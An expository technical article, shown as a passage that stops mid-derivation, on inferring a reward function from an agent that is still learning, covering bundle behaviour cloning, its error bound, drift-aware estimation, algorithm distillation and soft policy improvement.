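# Inferring the reward function of an agent that is still learning

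## What it means to infer a reward from an agent that is still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, which scores what an agent does, from the agent's observed behaviour. Usually the agent is an expert that has finished learning and scores close to the maximum. In a newer version of the problem, named in 2019, the agent is a *learner* that is still improving. An *observer* sees the learner's behaviour but not its rewards, and tries to infer the reward function.

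Such data arise when an agent's reward must be inferred before it has finished learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of several agents in one environment, where each must infer the others' rewards before any of them is an expert, so that it can cooperate or compete with them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers human learners. Its example is a film recommendation system that has to infer a user's taste while the user is still discovering it, trying a range of genres before deciding on thrillers.

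### States, actions and returns

One example is the seven-by-seven grid in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024). An agent starts in the top left square and can move right, left or down. It receives a reward of 20 for reaching the goal in the bottom right square, and a penalty of between 2 and 5 points for every other square.

Each square is a *state* and each move an *action*. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability with which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

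$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent is three moves from the goal. A route through two squares that cost 2 points each has a return of −2 − 1.8 + 16.2 = 12.4, while a route through two squares that cost 5 points each has a return of 6.7. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Reinforcement learning searches for such a policy by trial and error.

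### From behaviour back to reward

*Behaviour cloning* copies an expert by fitting a policy to recorded state-action pairs with supervised learning, treating the expert's action in each state as the correct answer. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour sensible. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two using a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no example to follow at a junction the expert never passed. A robot with a recovered reward, say one that favours high speed limits and few stop signs, can plan routes the expert never drove.

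According to Gammelli and colleagues, most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward function to account better for the demonstrations and adjusting a policy to maximise the current reward function, until they converge. However, many reward functions fit the same optimal policy. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning from a Learner* that even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Researchers therefore add a tie-breaking rule. Some prefer the reward that separates the expert's policy most widely from worse ones, while others prefer the reward that requires them to assume as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show.

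All of this depends on inferring value from choices. If the expert moves down instead of left, the observer concludes that moving down is at least as good. This inference is sound only if the expert is close to optimal. It also requires the expert's policy to be fixed, because the observer estimates how often the expert takes each action by pooling many visits to the same state. Suppose a learner goes left on 60% of its early visits to a square and on none of an equal number of late visits. In the pooled data, it goes left 30% of the time, but the learner may never have followed a policy with that rate.

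An observer who ignores this can mistake clumsiness for preference. A beginner in the grid moves at random and so goes left about a third of the time. To explain that as expert play, the observer has to place value on squares to the left. Likewise, the film viewer who samples a range of genres would appear to like all of them. Something similar may have happened in an experiment by Jacq and colleagues with Hopper, a simulated hopping robot that often falls over early in training. They trained an agent on the reward they had recovered and scored it on a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed policy and 1 is its last. The agent scored −0.99, worse than the beginner. They guess that the fallen position, in which the robot is more or less stuck, was mistaken for a rewarding one. They did not test this, but the result is a useful warning because their method was designed for learners.

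When an agent is still learning, its policy changes while its reward function stays fixed. Two related problems are easy to confuse with inferring that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) covers how to find the rewards compatible with a set of demonstrators who all fall short of the optimum by no more than a known amount, which doesn't require modelling how they learn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) includes an analysis of agents that climb the gradient of a reward that occasionally jumps, so the observer has to track the reward as it changes.

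### The learner and the observer

Jacq and colleagues illustrate their setting with a story about Bob, who speaks only French and watches Alice learn a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Nobody can explain the rules to Bob, so he tries to infer Alice's goal from how her play changes. In the formal version, the observer assumes that a reward function drives the learner's behaviour and that the learner is getting better by that same function while the observer watches. A policy $\pi_2$ improves on $\pi_1$ if its expected return is higher. The observer then looks for a single reward function that explains the whole series of policy changes, from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ and onwards.

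The observer hopes to recover a reward accurate enough to train an agent that outperforms the learner. Imitating the learner would be a poor aim, because it may still be far from competent when the recording stops. The observer is trying to infer the training reward, which drives the learner's updates and may differ from the goal that the resulting policy pursues.

The literature is small. Jacq and colleagues named the problem in 2019 and solved it for learners that make soft policy improvements, updates that make each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value divided by a temperature. In 2020 Ramponi and colleagues objected that many algorithms, and people too, have setbacks while they learn. They assumed instead that the learner takes policy-gradient steps, which move the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return, and that the reward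 is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. In 2024 Sivakumar and colleagues kept the gradient steps, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, and added bundle behaviour cloning, which fits one policy to each group of consecutive trajectories. In 2026 Abdel Sadek and colleagues approached the question from online learning theory, citing none of the three earlier papers. They proved that if the observer knows only that the learner is no-regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed choice goes to zero over time, then in general the observer can find out only which action the learner prefers in each state.

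### What the observer has to work with

The difficulty of the task depends heavily on what the observer holds, and the published methods cover three situations.

Ramponi and colleagues first assume that the observer can see the parameters, the numbers that define the learner's policy, after every update. The observer also knows the size of each step and how a small change in the parameters would alter the features the learner encounters. The reward is the only unknown, and finding it becomes a regression problem. Someone who had saved copies of a policy throughout training would have roughly this information.

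**Trajectories labelled by update.** More often the observer sees only behaviour. Jacq and colleagues give their observer a series of batches $D_1, \ldots, D_K$, where $D_k$ contains only behaviour from the learner's $k$-th policy. The observer has to estimate each policy from its batch before comparing one with the next. In their experiments with simulated robots, each batch held 2,048 state-action pairs. They chose a learning algorithm that keeps the policy fixed while it gathers each batch, and they acknowledge that the problem is harder when the policy changes after every action.

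In the **one unlabelled stream** setting, the observer sees behaviour in chronological order, with no marks to show where one policy ends and the next begins. Sivakumar and colleagues use a long sequence of short trajectories, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a single episode of states and actions. The observer may still know a lot without labels. Sivakumar and colleagues, for example, assume that it knows the learner's update rule and learning rate and can see every state and action.

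### What learning data add, and what they cost

An expert's demonstrations repeat the same good routes, so they give an observer little information about other situations. Ramponi and colleagues offer the contrasting example of a driver who is learning a new circuit. The beginner gets into many kinds of situations, some of them dangerous, and an observer can tell from how she deals with them which to seek and which to avoid. Someone who had watched only an expert would not know what to do in a position that experts never get into. Jacq and colleagues consider the mistakes valuable in themselves, provided that the learner later corrects them, because an observer learns from them what to avoid as well as what to do.

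The order of events is also informative. Suppose that in one square of the grid, the learner at first goes right, left and down equally often, but after an update goes down half the time and left only a fifth of the time. Both policies are far from optimal, but the shift suggests that down has turned out better than left, which no single snapshot of the learner would have revealed. To infer a reward from this shift, however, the observer needs some model of how the learner learns. In a neural network, the same parameters govern behaviour in many squares, so an update prompted by events in one square can change behaviour in another.

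However, each policy exists only briefly, so it produces little data. In the grid used by Sivakumar and colleagues, a trajectory lasts 15 steps, so even 15 trajectories yield only 225 state-action pairs. That is an average of fewer than five per square, and the learner does not spread its visits evenly. When the researchers trained their reward network ten times, the estimates agreed best for the squares that the learner visited most and varied most in places like the bottom left corner. This somewhat weakens the argument from the beginner's wanderings, because a learner reaches states that an expert avoids, but often too rarely for a firm estimate of their rewards.

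Exploration also makes the reward harder to infer. A learner tries actions because it does not yet know their value, and early on these trials can hide any sign of improvement. Ramponi and colleagues used learning steps 10 to 20 in their experiments with simulated robots and left out the earlier ones as too noisy. An observer cannot make up for noise by watching indefinitely because, as Ramponi and colleagues note, learning ends, and there are then no more updates to observe.

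### Rewards that differ only by shaping

More data would not remove every ambiguity. *Potential-based shaping* is a change to the reward, built from a function of the state, that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Take any function $f$ that assigns a number to each state. The shaped reward is

$$\bar r(s,a) = r(s,a) + f(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over the states to which the action may lead. In plain words, the agent receives the value of $f$ for the state it is leaving and pays the discounted value of $f$ for the state it enters. Jacq and colleagues credit the idea to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, and they prove that it carries over to learners that earn a bonus for keeping their choices random.

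Suppose $f$ is 10 on one square of the grid and zero on all the others, with $\gamma$ at 0.9 again. Entering that square now reduces the agent's reward by 9. Leaving it on the next move adds 10, which is worth 9 after one step of discounting, so the two cancel. Over an endless trajectory every such term cancels except the first, $f(s_0)$, which the agent gets whatever it does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Yet a colour map of the shaped reward would show a penalty for entering the square and a bonus for leaving it, and an observer who judges by optimal behaviour alone cannot rule that map out.

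### Testing a recovered reward

Comparing the recovered reward with the true one number by number would count harmless shaping as error, so most experiments use a retraining test instead. Researchers train a fresh agent on the recovered reward in the same environment, then score the finished policy on the true reward. The zero reward is consistent with any behaviour, but it fails this test because an agent trained on it has nothing to improve.

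Jacq and colleagues tested this on a small grid of their own, with an observer that knew the environment's workings and the learner's exact policies before and after one update. The learner began by choosing all actions equally often, which scored −19.7 on the true reward, and one soft policy improvement raised its score to 0.72. An agent trained on the reward recovered from this update scored 5.68, the highest score possible. Sivakumar and colleagues, whose observer had only trajectories, report an average score of 57.8 for agents trained on the recovered reward and 57.5 for agents trained on the true one, a difference well within the spread of their results.

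The test requires the true reward, so it can validate a method in experiments but cannot check an answer in practice, where the true reward is unknown. A pass also holds only for the environment in which the agent trained. The shaping term contains an average over next states, so if the environment changes and actions lead to different states, terms that used to cancel may no longer cancel. The new agent is also not always entirely fresh. In their robot experiments, Jacq and colleagues started it from a clone of the learner's last recorded behaviour, which gave it a head start that did not come from the recovered reward. Ramponi and colleagues started theirs from the learner's own initial policy, which makes the comparison fairer.

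## Estimating a policy that changes while it is being observed

An observer with only an unlabelled stream of behaviour has to estimate the learner's policies before comparing them. Pooling only a few trajectories leaves too little data to estimate a policy well, but pooling many averages over different policies. Bundle behaviour cloning, the method of Sivakumar and colleagues, handles this trade-off with a single number, the bundle size $B$.

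### Bundle behaviour cloning step by step

The observer starts with $E$ trajectories in the order the learner produced them. It assumes the learning rate is small, so consecutive policies are close together. It then takes four steps.

1. Cut the sequence into bundles of $B$ consecutive trajectories.
2. For each state, count how often the learner took each action within the bundle, and divide by the number of visits. The result is a target distribution $\rho_{b_k}(s)$ for bundle $k$.
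3. Fit a policy network with weights $\psi_k$ to these targets by minimising the mean squared error, summed over all states.
4. Start the network for the next bundle from the weights just found, and repeat.

If a bundle contains five visits to a square, and the learner goes down three times, right once and left once, the target for that square is 0.6 for down, 0.2 for right and 0.2 for left. A square with only one visit has a target that puts all the probability on one action, yet it counts as much as a square with sixty visits because the sum in step 3 weights every state equally. The published algorithm does not specify a target for a square with no visits in the bundle.

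Step 4 matters because two networks can produce the same action probabilities from different weights. The next stage trains a reward network on the differences $\psi_{k+1} - \psi_k$, so an arbitrary jump in the weights would look like learning. Starting each fit from the previous one makes such jumps less likely. To limit their effect, Sivakumar and colleagues also pass on only the last layer of each clone's weights.

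### Separate and sliding bundles

The observer can cut a sequence of $E$ trajectories into separate bundles of $B$, which gives about $E/B$ bundles, or slide a window of length $B$ along the sequence one trajectory at a time, which gives $E - B + 1$. Sivakumar and colleagues split 5,000 trajectories into 333 separate bundles of 15. A sliding window would have given them 4,986.

The extra bundles contain no extra data. Two adjacent sliding bundles share 14 of their 15 trajectories and differ by only two: the one that drops out and the one that enters. If every trajectory visits a given square equally often, the pooled estimate for that square changes by

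$$\frac{\hat\pi^{\,k+B} - \hat\pi^{\,k}}{B}$$

where $\hat\pi^{\,k}$ stands for the action frequencies in trajectory $k$ alone. The whole difference therefore rests on two trajectories. Fifteen successive sliding steps add up to exactly one step between separate bundles, so a sliding window shows more precisely when the policy moved but gives no further evidence of how far.

For a single comparison, separate bundles are better than sliding ones. If the learner changes at a steady rate, adjacent separate bundles of 15 differ 15 times as much as adjacent sliding ones, but the chance error in the difference is only about four times as large, because this ratio grows with the square root of $B$.

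### What the pooled counts estimate

Suppose a bundle covers a period in which the learner changes its mind about a square. It makes 90 early visits, going left with probability 0.9, and 10 late visits, going left with probability 0.1. The pooled data then show it going left about 82% of the time. The plain average of the two policies is 50%. In general, the counts estimate a mixture that weights each policy by how often it visited the state:

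$$\bar\pi(a|s) = \frac{\sum_i n_i(s)\, \pi^i(a|s)}{\sum_i n_i(s)}$$

where $n_i(s)$ is the number of visits that policy $\pi^i$ made to state $s$. An observer who took 0.82 for the late policy would be wrong by 0.72. One who took it for the early policy would be wrong by only 0.08.

These weights vary from square to square because an improving learner visits the squares on good routes more often over time and gradually abandons the others. The pooled estimate therefore mostly reflects late behaviour on the good routes and early behaviour in the abandoned squares, and the clone combines the two into a single policy.

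Pooling demonstrations can produce a clone that performs worse than every demonstration in the pool. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes a demonstrator that chooses left or right at random on its first move and then keeps going the same way, so it always reaches one end in time. A clone that sees only the current state must choose again at every step, so it wanders back and forth and sometimes runs out of time. More data would not help. An observer would get the same kind of clone from a learner that always went right in the first half of a bundle of demonstrations and always left in the second.

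### The error bound

Sivakumar and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a bundle's clone, $\hat\pi^{1:B}$, as an estimate of $\pi^1$, the first policy in the bundle. They measure the gap between two policies in a state by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. They assume that the learner's policy changes by no more than $\epsilon$ in any state from one trajectory to the next. Then, with probability at least $(1-\delta)^2$,

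$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi^1}} \left\| \hat\pi^{1:B}(\cdot|s) - \pi^1(\cdot|s) \right\|_{\mathrm{tv}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma(B-1)\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4L}{BT} + 2\epsilon^2(B-1)^2, \qquad L = \ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

The left side is the squared distance averaged over states with weights $d^{\pi^1}$, which are proportional to $\pi^1$'s discounted visits to each state. On the right, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $T$ is the number of state-action pairs in one trajectory, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies (the theorem requires a finite set), and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure.

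For comparison, behaviour cloning from the first trajectory alone has the bound $2L/T$, which Sivakumar and colleagues take from *FLAMBE* (2020), a paper on learning representations for reinforcement learning. A bundle has $B$ times as much data, so the same result bounds the clone's squared distance from the bundle's average policy by $2L/(BT)$. The average policy is at most $(B-1)\epsilon$ away from $\pi^1$. Splitting the squared distance between the clone and $\pi^1$ into these two parts introduces a factor of 2, which gives the sampling term $4L/(BT)$ and the drift term $2\epsilon^2(B-1)^2$. The remaining term accounts for the mismatch between the states that the whole bundle visited, where the data come from, and the states that $\pi^1$ visits, where the error is measured.

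The proof takes the average policy to be the plain average, but the counts estimate a visit-weighted mixture. This matters little because the proof allows for a distance of $(B-1)\epsilon$ from the first policy, which covers any weighting, even one that puts all the weight on the last policy. A plain average of steadily drifting policies is at most $(B-1)\epsilon/2$ from the first, so it needs only half that allowance.

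Some invented numbers show when bundling pays. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, $T$ be 100 and $L$ be 10.

| Data used | State mismatch | Sampling | Drift | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory | none | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| $B = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | 0.0036 | 0.2 | under 0.0001 | 0.204 |
| $B = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | 0.0324 | 0.04 | under 0.0001 | 0.072 |
| $B = 3$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 0.72 | 0.133 | 0.0008 | 0.854 |

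Bundling ten trajectories cuts the bound by almost two thirds for a slow learner. If the learner changes a hundred times faster, bundling even three gives a much worse bound than using a single trajectory, almost entirely because of state mismatch.

A bundle of two never gives a lower bound than a single trajectory. At $B = 2$ the sampling term is $4L/(2T)$, which equals the single-trajectory bound, and the other two terms can only add to it. Larger bundles lower the bound only if $\epsilon$ is below about $L(1-\gamma)/(12\gamma T)$, or roughly 0.0009 with these numbers. When $\epsilon$ is that small, the best bundle size is close to $\sqrt{L(1-\gamma)/(\gamma \epsilon T)}$, which gives 10 or 11 trajectories for the slow learner in the table.

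The grid experiment is well outside this range. Sivakumar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999 there, so with $B = 15$ the state-mismatch term is about 56,000 times $\epsilon$. A squared total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.000018. Even a learner that takes all 5,000 trajectories to replace one action with another in a single square, at a steady pace, changes by 0.0002 per trajectory, which is 11 times too fast.

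Part of this comes from the form of the proof. A discount factor of 0.999 corresponds to a horizon of about 1,000 steps, but a trajectory in the grid ends after 15, so two similar policies have little time to reach different squares. A proof for 15-step trajectories would replace a factor of about 2,000 with 14, but it would leave the sampling term, which is also too large. Even if the candidates were only the deterministic policies for the grid, which pick one of three moves in each of 49 squares, there would be $3^{49}$ of them. $L$ would then be about 57 at $\delta = 0.05$, and $4L/(BT)$ would be 1.01 before accounting for any drift.

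The theorem therefore helps explain how $B$, $T$ and $\epsilon$ trade off, but it does not justify the choice of 15. Sivakumar and colleagues chose it by plotting how quickly the clones' last-layer weights changed from bundle to bundle. The weights changed faster with larger bundles, which they read as a sign that large bundles may break the assumption about $\epsilon$, though they note that the size of the weights does not measure the policy itself. The plot is also hard to interpret because larger separate bundles are further apart in time, so their clones would differ more even if the learner changed at the same pace. Moreover, $\epsilon$ is a property of the learner, so regrouping the data cannot change it.

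### The independence assumption

Sivakumar and colleagues extend the single-policy bound to a bundle by assuming that the policies in it are independent of one another. They acknowledge that a learner's policies are dependent, since each is the previous one plus an update. They therefore try sampling differently, doubling the bundle to 30 trajectories and skipping every other state-action pair, which keeps the number of pairs at 225. Agents trained on the resulting reward scored 54.6 on average, compared with 57.8 for ordinary bundles, and still reached the goal.

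The cause of the drop is unclear. Skipping pairs reduces the amount of data but does not change the chain of updates, so the policies are still dependent. The wider bundle also covers twice as much drift, which could lower the score by itself.

The independence assumption is probably stronger than the proof requires. The clone estimates the probability of an action given the state, and statistical bounds exist for sequences in which each draw depends on earlier ones, as long as the past determines the policy before the learner draws its next action. Replacing the assumption with such a bound would make the sampling term more credible, but it would not reduce the bias from drift.

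### Signal and noise between bundles

The theorem concerns the accuracy of one clone, but the reward estimate depends on the difference between two. The policies inside a bundle must be nearly identical for its clone to be accurate, while policies in neighbouring bundles must differ for the observer to infer the reward. When the agent learns more slowly, the observer can estimate each policy more accurately, but the differences between bundles are smaller.

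In the favourable case in the table, the bound is 0.072. This is a squared distance, so it permits a typical error of about 0.27 in each clone's action probabilities. But if the policy moves by at most 0.0001 per trajectory, the average policies of two adjacent bundles of ten differ by at most 0.001. The same problem arises for any discount factor above one third, because the state-mismatch term alone is then larger than the square of the greatest possible difference between two adjacent bundles. The guarantee can therefore never confirm that an observed change between adjacent bundles is real.

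A guarantee describes the worst case, so the actual errors may be much smaller, but simple counting suggests that they are still large. A bundle gives only about 4.6 visits per square. If the learner goes down half the time, the standard error is about 0.23 for the observed share of downward moves and about 0.33 for the difference between two bundles. The slow learner described above, which replaces one action with another over 5,000 trajectories, changes by 0.003 between adjacent bundles, about a hundredth of the standard error of that difference.

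The evidence is much better over the whole run. Between the first and last thirds of that learner's trajectories, the policy changes by 0.67. If we again assume that the learner visits all squares equally often, each third contains about 510 visits to the square, so the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.03. This may be why the method succeeded in the grid despite such small bundles. It fits one reward function to all the differences at once, which lets some of the noise cancel, and a network that uses the same weights for every square can pool evidence across squares.

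The observer could therefore use larger bundles, or compare bundles that are further apart. With separate bundles and a steady learner, quadrupling $B$ makes the change between neighbouring bundles four times as large and halves the noise. But the learner's update rule describes a single step. Over hundreds of trajectories the learner takes many steps, each from a different policy, and treating them as one step introduces a different kind of error. The best bundle size for estimating a policy is therefore not generally the best for inferring a reward, and the theorem covers only policy estimation.

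### Letting the data set the window

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the estimation problem. Someone receives one sample at a time from a distribution that drifts, and wants to know what the distribution is now. As Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, explains, an estimate from the $r$ most recent samples has an expected error of order

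$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{r}} + \Delta_r$$

where $k$ is the number of possible outcomes and $\Delta_r$ is the largest total variation distance between the current distribution and any of the last $r$. A longer window reduces the statistical error and increases the drift error. In the worst case, no method can beat the best choice of $r$ by more than a constant factor. More data therefore eventually stop helping, whereas with a fixed distribution the error would shrink towards zero. If the distribution moves by at most $\Delta$ per sample, the best window has a length of order $(k/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$ and leaves an error of order $(k\Delta)^{1/3}$.

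These formulas give a rough check on bundles of 15. The samples here are the learner's visits to one square, where it has three possible actions. The slow learner changes by 0.0002 per trajectory and visits an average square about 0.31 times per trajectory, so it changes by about 0.00065 per visit. If the unknown constants are close to 1, the best window is about 190 visits, or about 630 trajectories, and leaves an error of about 0.13. An observer that estimated each square separately would therefore do best with windows about 40 times as long as the published ones. The best window would be shorter if the learner changed faster or if the observer used a network that shares evidence between squares.

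An observer rarely knows in advance how fast the learner's policy changes, but it may not need to. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents a general technique that achieves almost the same error as a method given the size of the drift beforehand. Mazzetto adapts the technique to discrete distributions with an algorithm that starts from the latest sample and considers windows of the latest 2, 4, 8 and so on samples. At each size, it compares the new estimate with those from the shorter windows it has accepted. If they differ by more than chance could plausibly explain, which indicates drift, the algorithm returns the estimate from the longest accepted window. It also calculates the chance error from the samples themselves, so it needs less data when, for instance, the learner nearly always takes one of two actions than when three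 actions are equally common.

This would replace a guess at $B$ with a rule, but it does not transfer directly to a learner. The proofs assume independent samples, while a learner's next policy depends on the results of its last actions. The method also uses only earlier visits, whereas an observer with a complete recording can use later ones too. Each square would have its own window, so the observer would be combining estimates from different periods into one policy. Noise would also remain a problem, because with five visits to a square, the margin for chance is so wide that the algorithm would miss most real changes.

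### Time as an input

Estimating the policy from a window of observations treats it as constant within the window and ignores all data outside. The observer could instead fit one network to all the data, with the position in training as an input alongside the state. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* notes that conditioning on the timestep would fix the cloned policy that wanders in its example, though practitioners do not usually do this. The timestep in that example is the position within an episode, whereas an observer of a learning agent would use the position within the whole of training.

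A network that takes time as an input still has to balance bias against noise. It will follow chance fluctuations if its output can change quickly over time, and blur real updates if its output can change only slowly. It also has one set of weights for the whole run, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues infer the reward from changes in the clones' weights. The observer would have to work from changes in the action probabilities instead. This suits methods that invert a soft policy improvement, because they compare policies directly.

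### Imitating a supervisor that converges

Some imitation learning methods allow for a demonstrator that changes, but try to match only its final policy. *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan et al., 2019) considers a robot that imitates an improving supervisor, such as a person who is getting used to the controls. In each round the robot acts, the supervisor labels the states the robot reached with the actions it should have taken, and the robot updates its policy. The aim is to match the last supervisor, $\psi_N$, although every label before the final round comes from an earlier one.

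They measure success by regret, the robot's total error minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. Regret against the final supervisor is at most the ordinary regret, measured against each round's own labels, plus

$$4D \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| \psi_N(s^i_t) - \psi_i(s^i_t) \right\|\right]$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions and $s^i_t$ is the state at step $t$ of round $i$. The extra cost is thus the accumulated gap between the earlier supervisors and the last one. If the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/i$, the gaps over 1,000 rounds add up to about 7.5, or 0.0075 per round, and the average keeps falling as training goes on. Bad early labels do lasting harm only if the supervisor fails to settle down.

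This is reassuring for imitation but of limited use for inferring a reward. The robot must ask for labels on states it chooses, which an observer with a recording cannot do. The analysis also treats the differences between successive supervisors as an error that will fade, but the observer of a learner needs those differences as evidence. In one of their reward inference settings, Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the related assumption that the learner converges to a Boltzmann policy, which picks better actions exponentially more often but does not always pick the best.

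### Modelling the learner's memory

Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, model the changing policy itself. Their data consist of a context, a choice between two actions, and an outcome at each step. They assume the agent always takes the action it currently believes is better, and that this belief may be wrong and may change with experience.

The model has three parts. A network updates a hidden memory after each step, using the previous memory and the latest context, action and outcome. A second network turns the memory into a weight for each feature of the context, and the weighted sum is the benefit that the agent expects from acting. A smooth threshold then converts this expected benefit into a probability of acting. The memory is formed before the current context arrives, so it has to represent a general view rather than an answer to one case. The model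 does not require the agent to learn correctly, because the memory network can reproduce common biases, such as giving too much weight to recent events.

The model was applied to American transplant centres' decisions on whether to accept a donor liver. It gives heavy weight to a score of illness severity in 2002, when the score came into use, and less weight in later years, which agrees with clinicians' growing reluctance to rely on one number. The model also shows a centre becoming less likely to turn down an offer after it has turned one down and the patient has done badly.

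On held-out decisions, the memory model scored 0.824 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means every accepted offer is ranked above every refused one. A deep behaviour-cloning network with a fixed policy scored 0.803. The gain is modest, though the memory model uses only a linear rule at each step. Part of the gain may come from the memory model's use of outcomes, which ordinary behaviour cloning leaves out. The comparison does not include behaviour cloning fitted separately to successive periods, so it does not show how much simply grouping the data by period would have achieved.

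Several assumptions make Chan and colleagues' model hard to apply to a reinforcement learner. The model assumes that the observer sees the outcomes and that the agent wants them to be good, so it assumes much of what the observer is trying to infer. It also assumes that a decision does not affect which context comes next. It excludes exploration, because an agent that tries an action to learn about it is not taking the action it believes best. The researchers think this exclusion is acceptable for doctors, but it rules out most of the learners discussed so far. They also caution that the model gives only one plausible account of how the agent reached its decisions.

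### Cloning the learning algorithm

A fixed model can reproduce a changing policy if its input includes enough of the past. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, define a learning algorithm as a function from a long history of observations, actions and rewards to a distribution over the next action. This turns the imitation of a learner into ordinary behaviour cloning. They record many learners, each on its own task, from its first attempts until it has learned, and train a transformer with parameters $\theta$ to minimise

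$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a^{(n)}_t \,\middle|\, h^{(n)}_{t-1},\, o^{(n)}_t\right)$$

where $n$ indexes the tasks, $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step and $o_t$ is the current observation. To predict the next action well, the model has to work out the learner's current policy from the history and also how the learner is about to improve on it.

The trained model then learns new tasks by itself with its parameters fixed. In one test, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark room. It had seen fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations, and it came close to the best possible score. A model trained only on experts' records mostly failed to explore. Learning depended on the length of the history in the input, because a short history contains behaviour but no improvement. The first signs of learning appeared when the input covered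 about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four.

Laskin and colleagues also found that a model trained on only every tenth episode of a training record learned faster than the original algorithm. Thinning the record resembles the observer's choice of how far apart to place its bundles, because it makes the improvement from one episode to the next easier to see. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which uses a different kind of sequence model, reports that learning becomes unstable if the record is too sparse, and that if it is too dense, the computation grows and the model may need more experience to learn a task.

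None of this can be applied directly to a learner whose rewards are hidden, because the histories contain the reward at every step, and in the dark rooms the reward is the only clue to the goal. The approach also needs far more data than a single recording. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the dark rooms and 4,000 for a three-dimensional maze, and *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) lists the need to train thousands of learners as a weakness. An observer who knew what kind of algorithm the learner used could perhaps simulate such learners on tasks with known rewards and train a model on their histories. The observer could then fill in the missing rewards in the real recording using a candidate reward function, and check how well the model predicted the learner's actions. Laskin and colleagues do not attempt this, and the result would depend on how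 closely the simulated learners resembled the real one.

Successors have kept the same basic design. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) still trains on complete learning histories and defines the algorithm as a function from past experience to actions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the choice of histories the critical design variable. According to the survey, records from noisy policies may be closer to what a model will encounter in use, but they can make it unclear what the model should learn. Several groups therefore filter or reorder the histories so that improvement stands out. An observer with one recording of one learner can discard the noisiest parts but has no other histories to choose from.

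## Recovering the reward from one soft policy improvement

After estimating two successive policies, the observer needs a rule for inferring the reward from the change between them. Jacq and colleagues derive one for a learner that makes soft policy improvements. If the learner follows the soft policy improvement update exactly and the observer knows both policies, one update is enough to recover the reward up to potential-based shaping.

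### Why the update has to be soft

The simplest way to improve a policy is to work out the value of every action and always take the best. An action's value, or *Q-value*, is the expected return from taking it once and following the current policy afterwards. An observer who sees this greedy update learns which action is best in each state but not by how much, because the new policy is the same whether the best action is ahead by 0.01 or by 100. A greedy learner also stops exploring, whereas most reinforcement learners keep trying other actions.

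Jacq and colleagues therefore assume that the learner earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus depends on the *entropy* of its policy in each state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s) \ln \pi(a|s)$$

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and about 0.69 if it chooses evenly between two. The learner's aim is to maximise the entropy-regularised return,

$$J_{\text{soft}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right]$$

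where the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward the learner will give up for randomness. The *soft Q-function* is the matching value of an action, and includes the entropy bonuses from the next state onwards. It satisfies

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a') - \alpha \ln \pi(a'|s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ takes there. An action is thus worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

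A soft policy improvement takes the soft Q-values of the old policy $\pi_1$ and sets

$$\pi_2(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{Z(s)}$$

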